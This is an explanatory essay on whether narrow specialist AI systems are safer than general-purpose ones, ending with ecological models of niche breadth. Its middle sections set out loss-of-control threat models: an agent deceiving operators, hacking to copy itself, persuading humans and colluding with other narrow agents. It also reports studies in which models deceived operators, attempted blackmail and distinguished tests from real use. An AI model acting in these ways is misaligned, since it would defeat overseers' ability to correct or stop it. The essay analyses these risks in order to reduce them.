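# Are narrow specialist AI systems safer than generalists, and at what cost?

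## What makes an AI system narrow, and what would "safer" mean?

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), each system did one job. A chess program played chess, and a spam filter sorted mail. Such systems are called narrow AI, or specialists. The language models that became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 are called general-purpose AI, or generalists, because a single model can translate a letter, correct a computer program and answer a question about tax law. Some researchers who worry about where generalists are heading propose a partial return to specialists, with many bounded systems, each good at one kind of task, replacing general agents that can do almost anything. Whether that would be safer, and what would be lost, depends a good deal on what people mean by "narrow" and "safer", and they use both words loosely.

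A widely used definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain. The report's glossary describes narrow AI as AI that its makers designed for a single task or a handful of closely related ones, such as playing chess, identifying animal species or putting search results in order. The first definition depends on what a system can do and the second on what its makers designed it to do, so a customer-service chatbot that runs on a general model arguably fits both.

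### How developers make a model

Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network answers an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers choose the data and the objective, but they do not program the network's skills by hand, so a model can have abilities that nobody planned.

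Training happens in stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model mostly learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

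Developers next fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, usually specialised set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Fine-tuning needs much less computing power than pre-training, but often a lot of human labour. Because it adjusts existing weights, the model usually keeps much of what it learned in pre-training, whether or not the new task requires it.

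Developers then turn the model into a product by adding an interface, filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, connections to other software, and sometimes "scaffolding", which is code that lets the model plan, use tools and work through a long task. With enough scaffolding, the product becomes an agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone download and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. The firm that sells the product is often not the one that trained the model, so a company can sell a "narrow" AI product without training anything.

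### Four things that "narrow" can mean

A system can be narrow in its training, competence, permissions or marketing. The word "narrow" is enough to describe a system that is narrow in all four ways, such as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. AlphaGo learned from professional games and from playing against itself, it could do nothing except play Go, it was allowed to make only legal moves on a board, and its makers presented it as a Go player.

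A system's stated purpose is no longer enough to show that it is narrow. Suppose a company licenses a general model, gives it a clinical-sounding name and instructs it to discuss only health. The model was trained on a large part of the internet and can still write software or draft a contract. Only the marketing is clearly narrow. The permissions may be narrow too, but some are easier to get around than others. An instruction to refuse other topics works only as long as the model follows it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Withholding a connection is a stronger limit, because a chatbot with no link to a pharmacy's ordering system cannot order drugs, whatever the user types.

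A system's training can also be broader or narrower than its competence. AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and some AI safety researchers use it as their standard example of a system without generality. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, a later version, as general-purpose AI, on the grounds that models of this kind are useful for several other tasks, including predicting how proteins interact, finding the sites where small molecules bind, and designing certain peptides. The disagreement is mostly about how to count tasks. A structural biologist would call these separate tasks, while someone comparing AlphaFold with ChatGPT would probably call them one. The second count seems more useful for a safety comparison with chatbots and general agents, and it puts AlphaFold well towards the narrow end. Researchers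 aim for the reverse combination, broad training with narrow competence, when they try to remove skills from a general model or copy only some of them into a smaller one.

A system's competence is also distinct from its permissions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars, and a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices. The systems in each pair could have equally narrow skills, but they differ in their *affordances*, the actions they are able to take. Even a short list of permitted actions can include some very consequential ones.

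Each kind of narrowness offers a different degree of assurance. A marketing label alone offers none. A limit on permissions lasts until someone changes the configuration or finds a way around it. A real limit on competence would remain even then, at least until someone trained the system in the missing skill. The term "specialist" is therefore most useful when it describes competence, meaning that a system can do only one task or a small family of tasks, however its makers trained or market it.

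### Breadth is one property and agency another

People who fear general AI agents are worried about at least two properties, their generality and their agency. One scheme in AI safety research separates three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task). AlphaFold has high intelligence within protein folding but little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has high autonomy but very little intelligence or generality. A hypothetical self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have both autonomy and intelligence, but under this scheme it would still pose a negligible risk of escaping human control because its generality is low. Systems that are high on all three would be the hardest to control, and that combination is one way to define artificial general intelligence (AGI).

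The verdict on the car is inferred from its low generality, and nobody has measured it. It also covers only loss of control, and the same car could still run someone over. But the scheme does show that narrowness is one of three ways to make a system more controllable. A developer can restrict what the system knows about, restrict what it may do unsupervised (for instance, by running it in a sealed-off computing environment), or use a model no more capable than the task demands.

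Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a slightly different set of dimensions, rating systems from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to affect the environment, and it is rated higher in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity rises as a system handles longer plans with more subgoals. Generality runs from a single speciality (1), through a closely related family of tasks such as board games (2) and several different domains (3), up to the full range of human cognitive work (5).

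| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The table's generality and autonomy scores do not rise and fall together, which shows that breadth and agency are different properties. ChatGPT-3.5 shares the highest generality score but has the lowest autonomy score, because it waits for a person to start each exchange and to act on its answers. The Waymo car leads on autonomy and efficacy but handles only driving-related tasks. The scores are two researchers' judgements, and today's general agents have far surpassed the language models in the table. The distinction still holds, because one fairly passive broad system and one very active narrow system are enough to establish it.

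Breadth comes mainly from training, while much of an agent's agency is added later by the people who deploy it. *How are AI agents used? (2026)*, a study of 177,000 tools built for AI agents, defines an agent's "action space", the set of things it can do, by its tools, and attributes its autonomy to how the system is configured. For example, someone can configure a coding agent such as Claude Code to complete many steps from a single prompt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise stress that the profile of one underlying model may vary hugely with its tools and environment. A safety assessment of a model can therefore go out of date without any retraining, and this applies to a specialist given new controls to operate as much as to a generalist.

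### Three kinds of harm

Whether a system is "safer" also depends on which risk is meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control among the malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. It is better to judge specialists on those two separately, because narrowness might reduce one much more than the other. The main risks to consider are therefore loss of control, deliberate misuse and accidents caused by unreliability. Systemic effects, such as lost jobs or weaker critical thinking among heavy users, depend largely on how widely people adopt AI, so they are a less direct test of whether a particular system is safe.

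*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their wishes. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as "one or more general-purpose AI systems" coming to operate outside anyone's control, which excludes specialists by definition. Whether a specialist, or a group of them, could escape control ought to be decided by evidence. The glossary also describes a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop being in charge, and this form does not obviously require general systems. Using evidence published before December 2025, the report's experts judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as operating autonomously. They also found it increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use,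 which makes reassuring test results harder to trust.

*Misuse* means that a person sets out to do harm and the system helps, which can happen even when the system works perfectly. Criminals already use general-purpose AI for scams, fraud and cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill useful to both defenders and attackers. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The risk of misuse depends on which skills a system has, and one dangerous skill may matter more than many harmless ones.

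*Accidents* can happen without anyone intending harm or the system resisting control. For example, a model might invent a fact, write faulty code or give misleading medical advice, and somebody acts on it. Agents increase the risk because people have less opportunity to step in before the damage is done. Accidents can happen during a system's normal work or in a situation unlike anything in its training. Narrowness could plausibly make a system safer because testers can examine a single task thoroughly, but a system with little experience outside that task may cope badly with unfamiliar situations.

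A system can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. The hypothetical car above poses very little loss-of-control risk, but it could cause fatal accidents. A claim that specialists are safer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which risks they are safer against.

### One specialist, or a whole collection?

A generalist should be compared with the full set of specialists needed to do its work. A single specialist has fewer ways to cause harm almost by definition, because it does less, so comparing it with a generalist can settle the argument before any evidence is considered. A hospital that used one general system to summarise notes, read scans, schedule staff and check prescriptions, for example, would need at least four specialists to replace it, along with software or people to carry information between them. The safety assessment would then have to include the errors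 of every specialist, errors in passing information between them, and any ability the specialists have only when connected. The cost assessment would have to include whatever the specialists do worse or at a higher price, and any job left undone because nobody built a system for it.

The comparison should also give both systems the same permissions. A protein predictor that only outputs coordinates will look very safe next to a general agent with access to a bank account and the internet, but most of that difference comes from the access. The comparison should match performance too, since a weak system is often safe simply because it is weak.

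The fair comparison depends on who is choosing. A clinic that only wants help reading scans can reasonably compare one specialist with one generalist. A government or an AI company deciding whether the world should keep building generalists faces a broader choice. Stopping would mean giving up everything generalists do, so it has to compare them with a whole collection of specialists that do the same work with the same permissions. If those specialists started out as copies of a general model, that model still exists, and its risks should be counted as part of the collection's.

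## Why would bounded systems be safer?

People who favour bounded systems tend to combine several arguments. The first is that escaping human control takes many skills, and a specialist lacks most of them. The second is that a system that never learned how to make a nerve agent cannot explain it to anyone. The third is that engineers can state what a bounded system should do and check whether it does it. The fourth is that people may be able to understand the internal workings of a small system. These arguments address different harms and need different kinds of narrowness, so one can be wrong without undermining the others.

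All four matter much less if the world's work can't be done without general agents. The engineer Eric Drexler has made the fullest attempt to show that it can.

### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) responded to a picture of AI that was common in safety research at the time, in which a single agent rewrites its own code, grows more capable with each rewrite and pursues its own goals. Drexler thought researchers had borrowed this picture from human minds, in which learning and acting go together. AI developers can separate the two by training a system, freezing it and releasing copies that do their work without learning anything further. He pointed out that an expert who could no longer form new memories would still be an expert.

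He proposed thinking about services instead of minds. He defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Translating a letter is a service to its reader, and spotting pedestrians is a service to the software that steers a car. Complicated services combine simpler ones, some of which only coordinate the others. For instance, a system that designs aircraft might send questions to separate systems for aerodynamics, materials and cost.

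Any fixed list of services would leave some jobs undone, so Drexler included the service of developing new services. When a client needs something that no existing system can do, some systems interpret the request and clarify it with the client, others propose a design and build it, and others look for faults, test the product before release and monitor it afterwards. The result is another bounded system. Drexler defined general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new abilities, so by his definition the whole arrangement is generally intelligent even if none of its parts is. He called it "comprehensive AI services" because the range of services could grow to cover nearly every task people wanted done.

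Drexler had two reasons for thinking general agents unnecessary. First, clients could already get whatever such an agent offered, including abilities that nobody had planned, so an unstable, self-modifying system would add danger without adding value. Second, automating AI research one job at a time would speed it up as much as an AI system that improved itself, which many researchers expected to bring the fastest progress. AI research, he argued, already consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing chips, creating benchmarks and searching for better network designs, and none of them requires competence at everything.

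On this account, the individual services are safe because their goals are bounded. An agent with almost any open-ended goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off and to gather resources, because both would help it succeed. Drexler argued that this reasoning does not apply to a task with a fixed end. A translation system that stops after translating a text gains nothing from still existing tomorrow, and spending effort on gathering resources would make it a worse translator. He thought this would be true however intelligent the system was, since a highly intelligent system can have a very modest goal.

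Drexler's translator is an unusual specialist, though. He thought it could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and he relied on training to direct that knowledge to a single task. This was easier to assume in 2019 than it is now, because broad training on text has since produced general-purpose language models. Someone who got hold of such a translator might need only new instructions or a little fine-tuning to give it a different job, which would remove the protection that a fixed task provides.

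Drexler warned that bad actors could misuse services, that companies could build addictive ones, and that someone could use the services together to develop a dangerous agent. He saw very little incentive for anyone to develop such an agent. But developers have since put great effort into general agents, which suggests that he underestimated their commercial appeal.

### Escaping control takes many skills

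Unlike Drexler's case, which rests on what a system is trying to do, a second argument rests on what it is able to do, so it would hold even if the system's goals went wrong. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe the abilities an AI agent would need to escape human control. The agent would have to deceive its operators until they could no longer stop it. It would need hacking skills to copy itself onto many computers, making it much harder to switch off, and perhaps to steal money. As long as robots remained clumsier than people, it would have to persuade humans to supply electricity, hardware and physical labour. Skill at AI research would let it improve itself, and a plan to take control would probably be complex and take a long time.

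The argument from missing skills assumes that an escape requires such a combination of skills, that the specialist lacks an essential part of it, and that the specialist can't get that part elsewhere. The second assumption is very plausible for many existing systems. Programs that predict protein structures, play chess or detect cancer in medical images can outperform people in their fields, but Bengio and colleagues consider them unlikely to have the general knowledge an escape would require. In *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, a passage from the New York Times, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mentions studies in which generative AI systems deceived their operators or tried blackmail. He similarly argues that AlphaFold and Waymo's cars will not do such things because they work within much tighter limits.

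AlphaFold only makes predictions, whereas a Waymo car acts. Bengio and colleagues propose two restrictions for specialists that act, which they call narrow agentic AIs. The first is to limit the system's intelligence. Developers can train it on a limited set of data for a specific task, or distil it from a generalist by training it to imitate the generalist's outputs in the chosen field. The field should exclude expertise in persuasion and hacking. The second is to limit the system's affordances, so that it can take only the actions its work requires, such as driving a car or operating laboratory robots for drug discovery. Each restriction offers some protection if the other fails. Limited affordances leave the system few ways to act even if it has learned more than its makers intended, and limited intelligence means it has little knowledge of how to exploit any equipment that somebody wrongly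 connects it to.

They think that if the field is carefully chosen, developers could have strong assurance that even a superhuman specialist "cannot by itself escape human control". The qualifier "by itself" matters because several narrow agents with complementary skills might collude if they had goals of self-preservation. Nobody would have to program them to do this, because working together at people's expense might be the most effective way for each to reach its goal. A narrow system might also find a way to create more capable versions of itself. Both possibilities undermine the premise that a specialist cannot get its missing skills from elsewhere.

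That premise also depends heavily on the domain. A protein predictor could become a thousand times more accurate and still be unable to write an email, so the argument seems to hold for it at any level of ability. Programming is different because it overlaps with hacking and AI research, two of the skills an escape would need. A mediocre programming specialist poses little danger of this kind, but one that matched the best human hackers and AI researchers might be able to steal money, use it to hire people, or train a second system that had the skills it lacked. A sufficiently persuasive system could also get people to use their skills for it, and Bengio and colleagues note that even an AI system confined to a sealed-off computer can act through its human operators. An AI system that ran a large company would need planning, persuasion and control of money to do its job, so specializing in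 business would hardly make it safer.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) supports bounded systems, but in *Keep the Future Human* he concedes that they may be hard to keep bounded. He defines the most dangerous AI by its combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and observes that pushing very hard on any one of these tends to raise the other two. If he is right, a specialist could become more general and autonomous as its makers improved it. One response is to keep monitoring the component abilities that could enable a loss of control, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues for even though the likelihood of such an event remains uncertain. The paper is about general-purpose systems, but a programming specialist would need the same checks.

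Missing skills are therefore good protection against one harm, an AI system actively escaping control, when the system is narrow in what it can do and its domain has little to do with computers or influencing people. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary accidents.

### Removing goals instead of breadth

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, which they describe as the three pillars of agency, to pose the dangers they discuss. A narrow agent has goals but limited intelligence and, ideally, limited affordances. They do not consider this the safest option and prefer a design called "Scientist AI", which has broad intelligence but no goals. Its only actions are to calculate how probable various answers are.

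Scientist AI has two parts. A "world model" generates theories that could explain the available observations, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Asked whether a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, it might return a probability of 0.7. The design follows Bayes' rule, which gives each theory a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

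The first factor is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. The second is the prior, which shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If the prior halves with each extra bit, a theory that is ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the other's weight when both fit the data equally well.

Bengio and colleagues see two safety benefits in this. The system should be less prone to overconfidence, because it considers several theories when several fit. And each question has exactly one correct probability given the theories, so a perfectly trained system would give that probability regardless of its effect on the world. Real neural networks only approximate this ideal, and much of the research plan is about handling the resulting errors.

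The two designs could work together. A general but non-agentic system could generate the training data for a narrow agent, and Scientist AI could check the agent's proposed actions and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm. But people could still misuse a system that has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could ask Scientist AI to help design a biological weapon, or could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. They propose using a second copy as a filter, along with laws and restrictions on access. Removing agency does little on its own to prevent misuse, but a system that also lacks dangerous knowledge might be harder to misuse.

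### A system cannot pass on what it never learned

The argument from missing knowledge also depends on three premises. The person who wants to do harm must lack expertise, not just materials or money. The system must lack that expertise too, rather than merely refuse to share it. And the person must have no other easy way to get it.

Aguirre illustrates the first premise with chemical weapons. Someone with enough money could already hire a team of chemists to produce a new one, but it is hard to find such a team and persuade its members to do something plainly illegal. An obedient AI system with the same expertise would remove both obstacles. The second premise matters most when developers publish a model's weights. Aguirre warns that once people can modify a powerful system, they can probably remove any built-in safety measures. If the system lacks knowledge of a subject, however, somebody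 would have to teach it that subject, which takes data, skill and computing power.

This argument does not require a specialist, because the risk of misuse depends more on which subjects a system knows than on how many. A broad system with a few well-chosen gaps would also work, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* lists "machine unlearning" as a way to suppress a general model's abilities in specific high-risk domains. And a specialist can still have dangerous knowledge. Aguirre would generally tie regulatory scrutiny to general capability, but he makes an exception for an expert virology system, which he thinks should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

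A collection of specialists that replaced a generalist would presumably include one for virology and one for chemistry, so the dangerous knowledge would still exist. But its owners could control access better, for example by giving the virology system only to vetted laboratories and the translation system to everybody. With a single generalist, every user has access to a model that contains the dangerous knowledge, so safety depends on refusals and filters.

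The protection from narrowness can also fail at a much lower level of ability than the argument from missing skills implies. A specialist is dangerous if it helps an attacker do more than they could without it, even if it is not superhuman. In some domains, developers cannot separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. Skill at finding security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and a system that writes persuasive health campaigns could probably write persuasive propaganda.

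### A bounded task is easier to specify and test

Many accidents involve neither an attacker nor an escape, and for these the case for bounded systems draws on ordinary engineering. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies system safety to AI, a discipline that has dealt with software in hazardous settings for decades. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of the whole system, including staff, procedures and surroundings as well as machines. They start with the accidents they want to prevent in a particular setting, then derive requirements for each component.

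A general-purpose model fits this method badly because it has no particular setting. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, connects the problem to what system-safety engineers call the "curse of flexibility". Software isn't limited by the strength of materials, as mechanical designs are, so designers keep adding functions and patches until the only constraint is people's ability to understand the result. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, considers the danger greatest when nobody knows what a program is supposed to do, "or even what it should not do". Dobbe sees generative AI as the extreme case and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that building simpler models would be more logical for many safety-critical uses.

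Dobbe's conclusion is a little stronger than his argument, which supports narrow uses at least as strongly as narrow models. A hospital that uses a general model only to summarise notes has a specific setting, so its engineers can study what would happen if a summary left out an allergy. They cannot rule out bad summaries by examining the model, but Dobbe says that a safe system can contain unreliable parts. Pilots fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because they have live measurements and training to fall back on. Dobbe also holds that no model, specialist or general, is safe in isolation. One of his examples is facial recognition, a narrow technology that can work perfectly and still do great harm when used by someone who wants to persecute a group.

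*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests restricting an agent's scope and permitted actions for straightforward jobs, such as processing claims or helping customers choose from a catalogue, even though this makes the agent far less general. Some of these agents take requests from anyone who contacts the business, including other AI agents. Even if such an agent has few permitted actions, it can receive a wide range of inputs, and testers have to consider both.

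### Tool AI and the demand for a number

Some advocates of bounded AI want developers to prove with numbers that it is safe. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) defines "tool AI" as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. He and Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that promotes tool AI as the alternative to AGI. Tegmark would let companies sell any AI tool that met national safety standards, with stricter standards for riskier tools, as governments already do for medicines and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its makers could show that they knew how to control it.

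Tool AI is not the same as specialist AI. Tegmark counts self-driving cars and today's military AI as tools. Aguirre would allow highly intelligent general systems that only answer questions, as well as general systems of roughly human ability, and his online definition in *Keep the Future Human* includes "human-competitive general-purpose AI" as an ingredient. He rules out systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He compares tools to a chainsaw and the alternative to a pet tiger, and does not claim that tools are harmless. Of the three writers, Marcus comes closest to arguing for specialists as such. Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable, so the dispute is over which systems qualify.

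Tegmark wants quantitative evidence to settle that. He cites a limit for jet engines of 0.0001% failures per hour, or one in a million. A standard statistical rule is that testers who observe no failures in *n* hours can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour. To show a rate below one in a million, they need 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a single machine.

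Boundedness makes the required test hours much easier to collect. A thousand identical copies of a specialist could collect the 3 million hours in about four months. Drexler made a similar point about self-driving cars, whose developers can pool the experience of a whole fleet. If a generalist's copies spread the same hours evenly over a thousand different tasks, each task would get only 3,000 hours, enough to show a failure rate below one in a thousand. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because success at one task can be evidence about another. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that nobody changes the system afterwards, and that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. The last assumption is already doubtful for some general models.

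Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest standards. Bengio and colleagues cite aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which by the same rule would take 3 billion hours to demonstrate. Aguirre asks for a number and "a reason to believe that number", and hopes mathematical proof can supply the reason. Engineers would write down a property, such as a human's ability to shut the program down at any time, and prove that the program has it. They can already do this for fairly short programs and simple properties. Aguirre expects AI proof tools to extend the method to the software around a model and perhaps to the model itself, though he calls the project very ambitious.

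A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Bengio and colleagues point out that a complete description of unacceptable behaviour could be impossibly long. Bounding the system's task shortens the description, but how much depends on the task. The rules of Go fit on a page. Aguirre notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to drive reliably enough, even though driving sounds like a narrow task. Programming is even harder to specify, because the output is another program that might do almost anything. A specification for persuasion would have to distinguish informing people from manipulating them.

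Testing can also be difficult when a system outperforms its testers, because they need an independent way to tell good answers from bad ones. A Go game has a winner and a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, but advice about a patient's long-term health may take decades to assess.

The testing argument is mainly about accidents, and it is strongest for stable tasks with clear results. Narrow permissions and a narrow use make the intended job testable, even if the underlying model is general. But the model's other abilities would remain untested, and only narrowing its competence would remove them.

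### Would a smaller system be easier to understand?

Engineers who cannot run billions of hours of tests usually rely on knowing how a machine works. They mostly do not know how neural networks work, and Aguirre compares reading a network's weights to looking for thoughts inside a brain. A specialist system might need fewer weights and hold less knowledge, which might let researchers work out what it was doing and so predict its behaviour. If so, inspection would help with every kind of harm, but most with loss of control, because it might expose a system that behaved well only during tests.

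Specialists can be much smaller than generalists. Aguirre reports that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that tasks very often do not need state-of-the-art intelligence. But a network far smaller than GPT-4 can still be much too large for anyone to read. A narrow task can also require a large network, as Drexler's example of a well-read translator shows.

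A narrow task also doesn't guarantee understandable behaviour. Go-playing systems found strategies that the best human players had not imagined, even though everybody knew what the systems were for and could see whether they had won. The problem probably gets worse as ability rises, because a system far better than people at a task may rely on patterns for which people have no concepts. The argument that narrow systems are easier to understand is still largely a hope compared with the arguments from missing skills and testing.

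Drexler accepted that individual components might remain opaque and looked for transparency in the connections between them. Developers can decide what information each component receives, what resources it has and which other components it may contact, and people can inspect what passes between them. Aguirre likewise imagines composite systems in which some parts are black boxes but people can monitor how the parts work together. This gives a collection of components an advantage over a single large model, provided that people can follow the messages. Aguirre notes that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in forms that people find harder to understand, and says that human understanding should take priority. Developers would have to enforce that rule and accept the loss of efficiency, because narrow components will not produce readable messages on their own.

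## When does breadth pay in nature, according to theory?

The case for bounded systems is about safety, and it doesn't settle how much the world would lose by giving up breadth. Ecologists have studied a similar question with mathematical models since the 1960s. Most habitats contain some species that live on many resources and others that depend on one or two, and the models are used to work out when each way of life succeeds. How far they apply to AI is a separate question, but they show precisely what the disadvantages of breadth could be.

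### Why are there any specialists?

A beetle that can eat ten kinds of plant finds food in more places than a beetle that can eat only one, and it survives if one of the plants disappears. If it also does as well on each plant as a specialist does, it should eventually replace the specialists, yet specialists are common. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) traces this puzzle to the ecologist Richard Levins's book *Evolution in Changing Environments* (1968). Levins concluded that adapting to several environments must have some disadvantage.

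The cost of generality is the performance an organism loses in one environment by being able to handle others as well. *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion* (Bono, Draghi and Turner, 2020) compares a generalist to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but may open a can less well than a can opener. *Evolution of Ecological Niche Breadth* (Sexton, Montiel and colleagues, 2017) describes a model by Ackermann and Doebeli in which a generalist that bears no such cost evolves and prevents separate specialist lineages from developing. When broadening the diet makes organisms in the model worse at taking up resources, the population tends to split into specialists instead.

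### Measuring breadth

Niche breadth is the range of conditions or resources that a species can use. In a 1966 article, *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins proposed an index for it:

B = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Each *p* is the share of the population that lives on one resource or in one habitat. A species split evenly between two resources has shares of 0.5 and 0.5, so B = 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. A species with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 also uses two resources, but it is much closer to a specialist, with B = 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.22.

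Levins chose the formula because it meets two requirements for a measure of breadth. A species that uses N resources equally has a breadth of N, and merging two equally broad populations that share no resources adds their breadths. Another formula, based on logarithms, also meets both requirements and gives about 1.38 for the 0.9 and 0.1 split. Levins thought neither was the "true" measure and recommended reporting both. In his study of fruit flies in Puerto Rico, he treated 21 collections made during 1962 as the "resources", so the greatest possible breadth was 21. By the first formula, *Drosophila melanogaster* had a breadth of 10.5 and *Drosophila repleta* had a breadth of 4.2.

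The index has two limits. It measures where organisms live, which depends on competitors and predators as well as on ability. It also describes a population, not an individual. If half the birds in a population eat only seeds and the other half eat only insects, the index is 2, the same as if every bird ate both equally. The theory has to distinguish these cases because a mixture of specialists can succeed where a single type of generalist fails.

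### The shape of the trade-off

Levins's main tool was the fitness set. Fitness here means the rate at which a type of organism multiplies. Levins drew a graph with fitness in one environment on the horizontal axis and fitness in another on the vertical axis. Each possible type of organism is a point on this graph, and the fitness set is all of these points. If the horizontal axis shows fitness in a wet environment and the vertical axis shows fitness in a dry one, a wet specialist sits at the lower right and a dry specialist at the upper left.

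If the types between the two specialists lie beyond a straight line joining them, the edge of the set bulges outwards and the set is convex; if they fall short of the line, it is concave. Levins argued that the shape depends on how much the environments differ compared with the variation one individual can tolerate. A body suited to 20°C works nearly as well at 19°C or 21°C, but may do badly at freezing or 40°C.

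Later models of parasites with two hosts gave a similar rule. According to Visher and Boots, specialists evolve when a generalist is less than half as fit on either host as the specialist is. This is the straight-line test for specialists with zero fitness on the other host, since the midpoint between 1 and 0 is 0.5.

### Averaging over one lifetime or over many

The shape of the set does not settle which type wins, because that also depends on how organisms encounter the two environments. Levins called an environment fine-grained if each individual meets many patches of both kinds during its life, and coarse-grained if each individual spends the relevant part of its life in only one. If *p* is the frequency of the wet environment, and W₁ and W₂ are an organism's fitness in wet and dry conditions, there are two ways to calculate its overall success:

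- When individuals meet both environments in one lifetime, it is the arithmetic mean, pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂.
- When conditions change from one generation to the next, it is the geometric mean, W₁ᵖ × W₂¹⁻ᵖ.

Gains and losses add together within an animal's lifetime but multiply across generations. An animal that feeds badly in a dry patch in the morning can make up for it in a wet patch in the afternoon. A bad year, however, leaves fewer parents, so the next good year starts from a smaller population.

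The table compares three hypothetical organisms: a specialist with a fitness of 1.0 in wet conditions and 0.2 in dry ones, a generalist with 0.5 in both, and an improved generalist with 0.7 in both.

| Type | Wet half the time: arithmetic mean | Wet half the time: geometric mean | Wet 90% of the time: arithmetic mean | Wet 90% of the time: geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist (1.0 and 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
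| Generalist (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Improved generalist (0.7 and 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When the two environments are equally common, the specialist has a higher arithmetic mean fitness than the ordinary generalist but a lower geometric mean. Suppose each organism's number of offspring is four times its fitness. Over one wet generation and one dry one, 100 specialists become 400 and then 320, while 100 generalists become 200 and then 400. If every individual instead met both environments during its life, the specialists would multiply by 2.4 each generation and the generalists by 2, giving 576 specialists and 400 generalists after two generations.

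Biologists call the generalist's strategy in a changing environment bet-hedging. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) describes one form of it, which lowers a lineage's arithmetic mean fitness but raises its geometric mean by reducing variation. The benefit is larger when the bad years are more severe. A specialist with zero fitness in dry conditions has a geometric mean of zero however well it does in wet ones, because a single dry generation wipes it out.

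Bet-hedging is less useful when one environment dominates. In this example, the specialist overtakes the ordinary generalist even on the geometric mean once more than about 57% of generations are wet. The improved generalist beats the specialist on both means when the environments are equally common, because 0.7 is above 0.6, the midpoint of the line between the wet specialist and an equally good dry specialist. But even this good compromise loses to the specialist on both means when 90% of generations are wet.

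A mixture of specialists can beat the ordinary generalist on both means. If half of each generation are wet specialists and half are dry specialists, the average fitness is 0.6 whether the year is wet or dry. Levins found that a mixture like this is the best strategy when the fitness set is concave and conditions vary over time. The mixture works only if each generation contains both types again, for instance because the same parents produce both. If each specialist produced only its own kind, its line would have a geometric mean of 0.45 and lose to the generalist.

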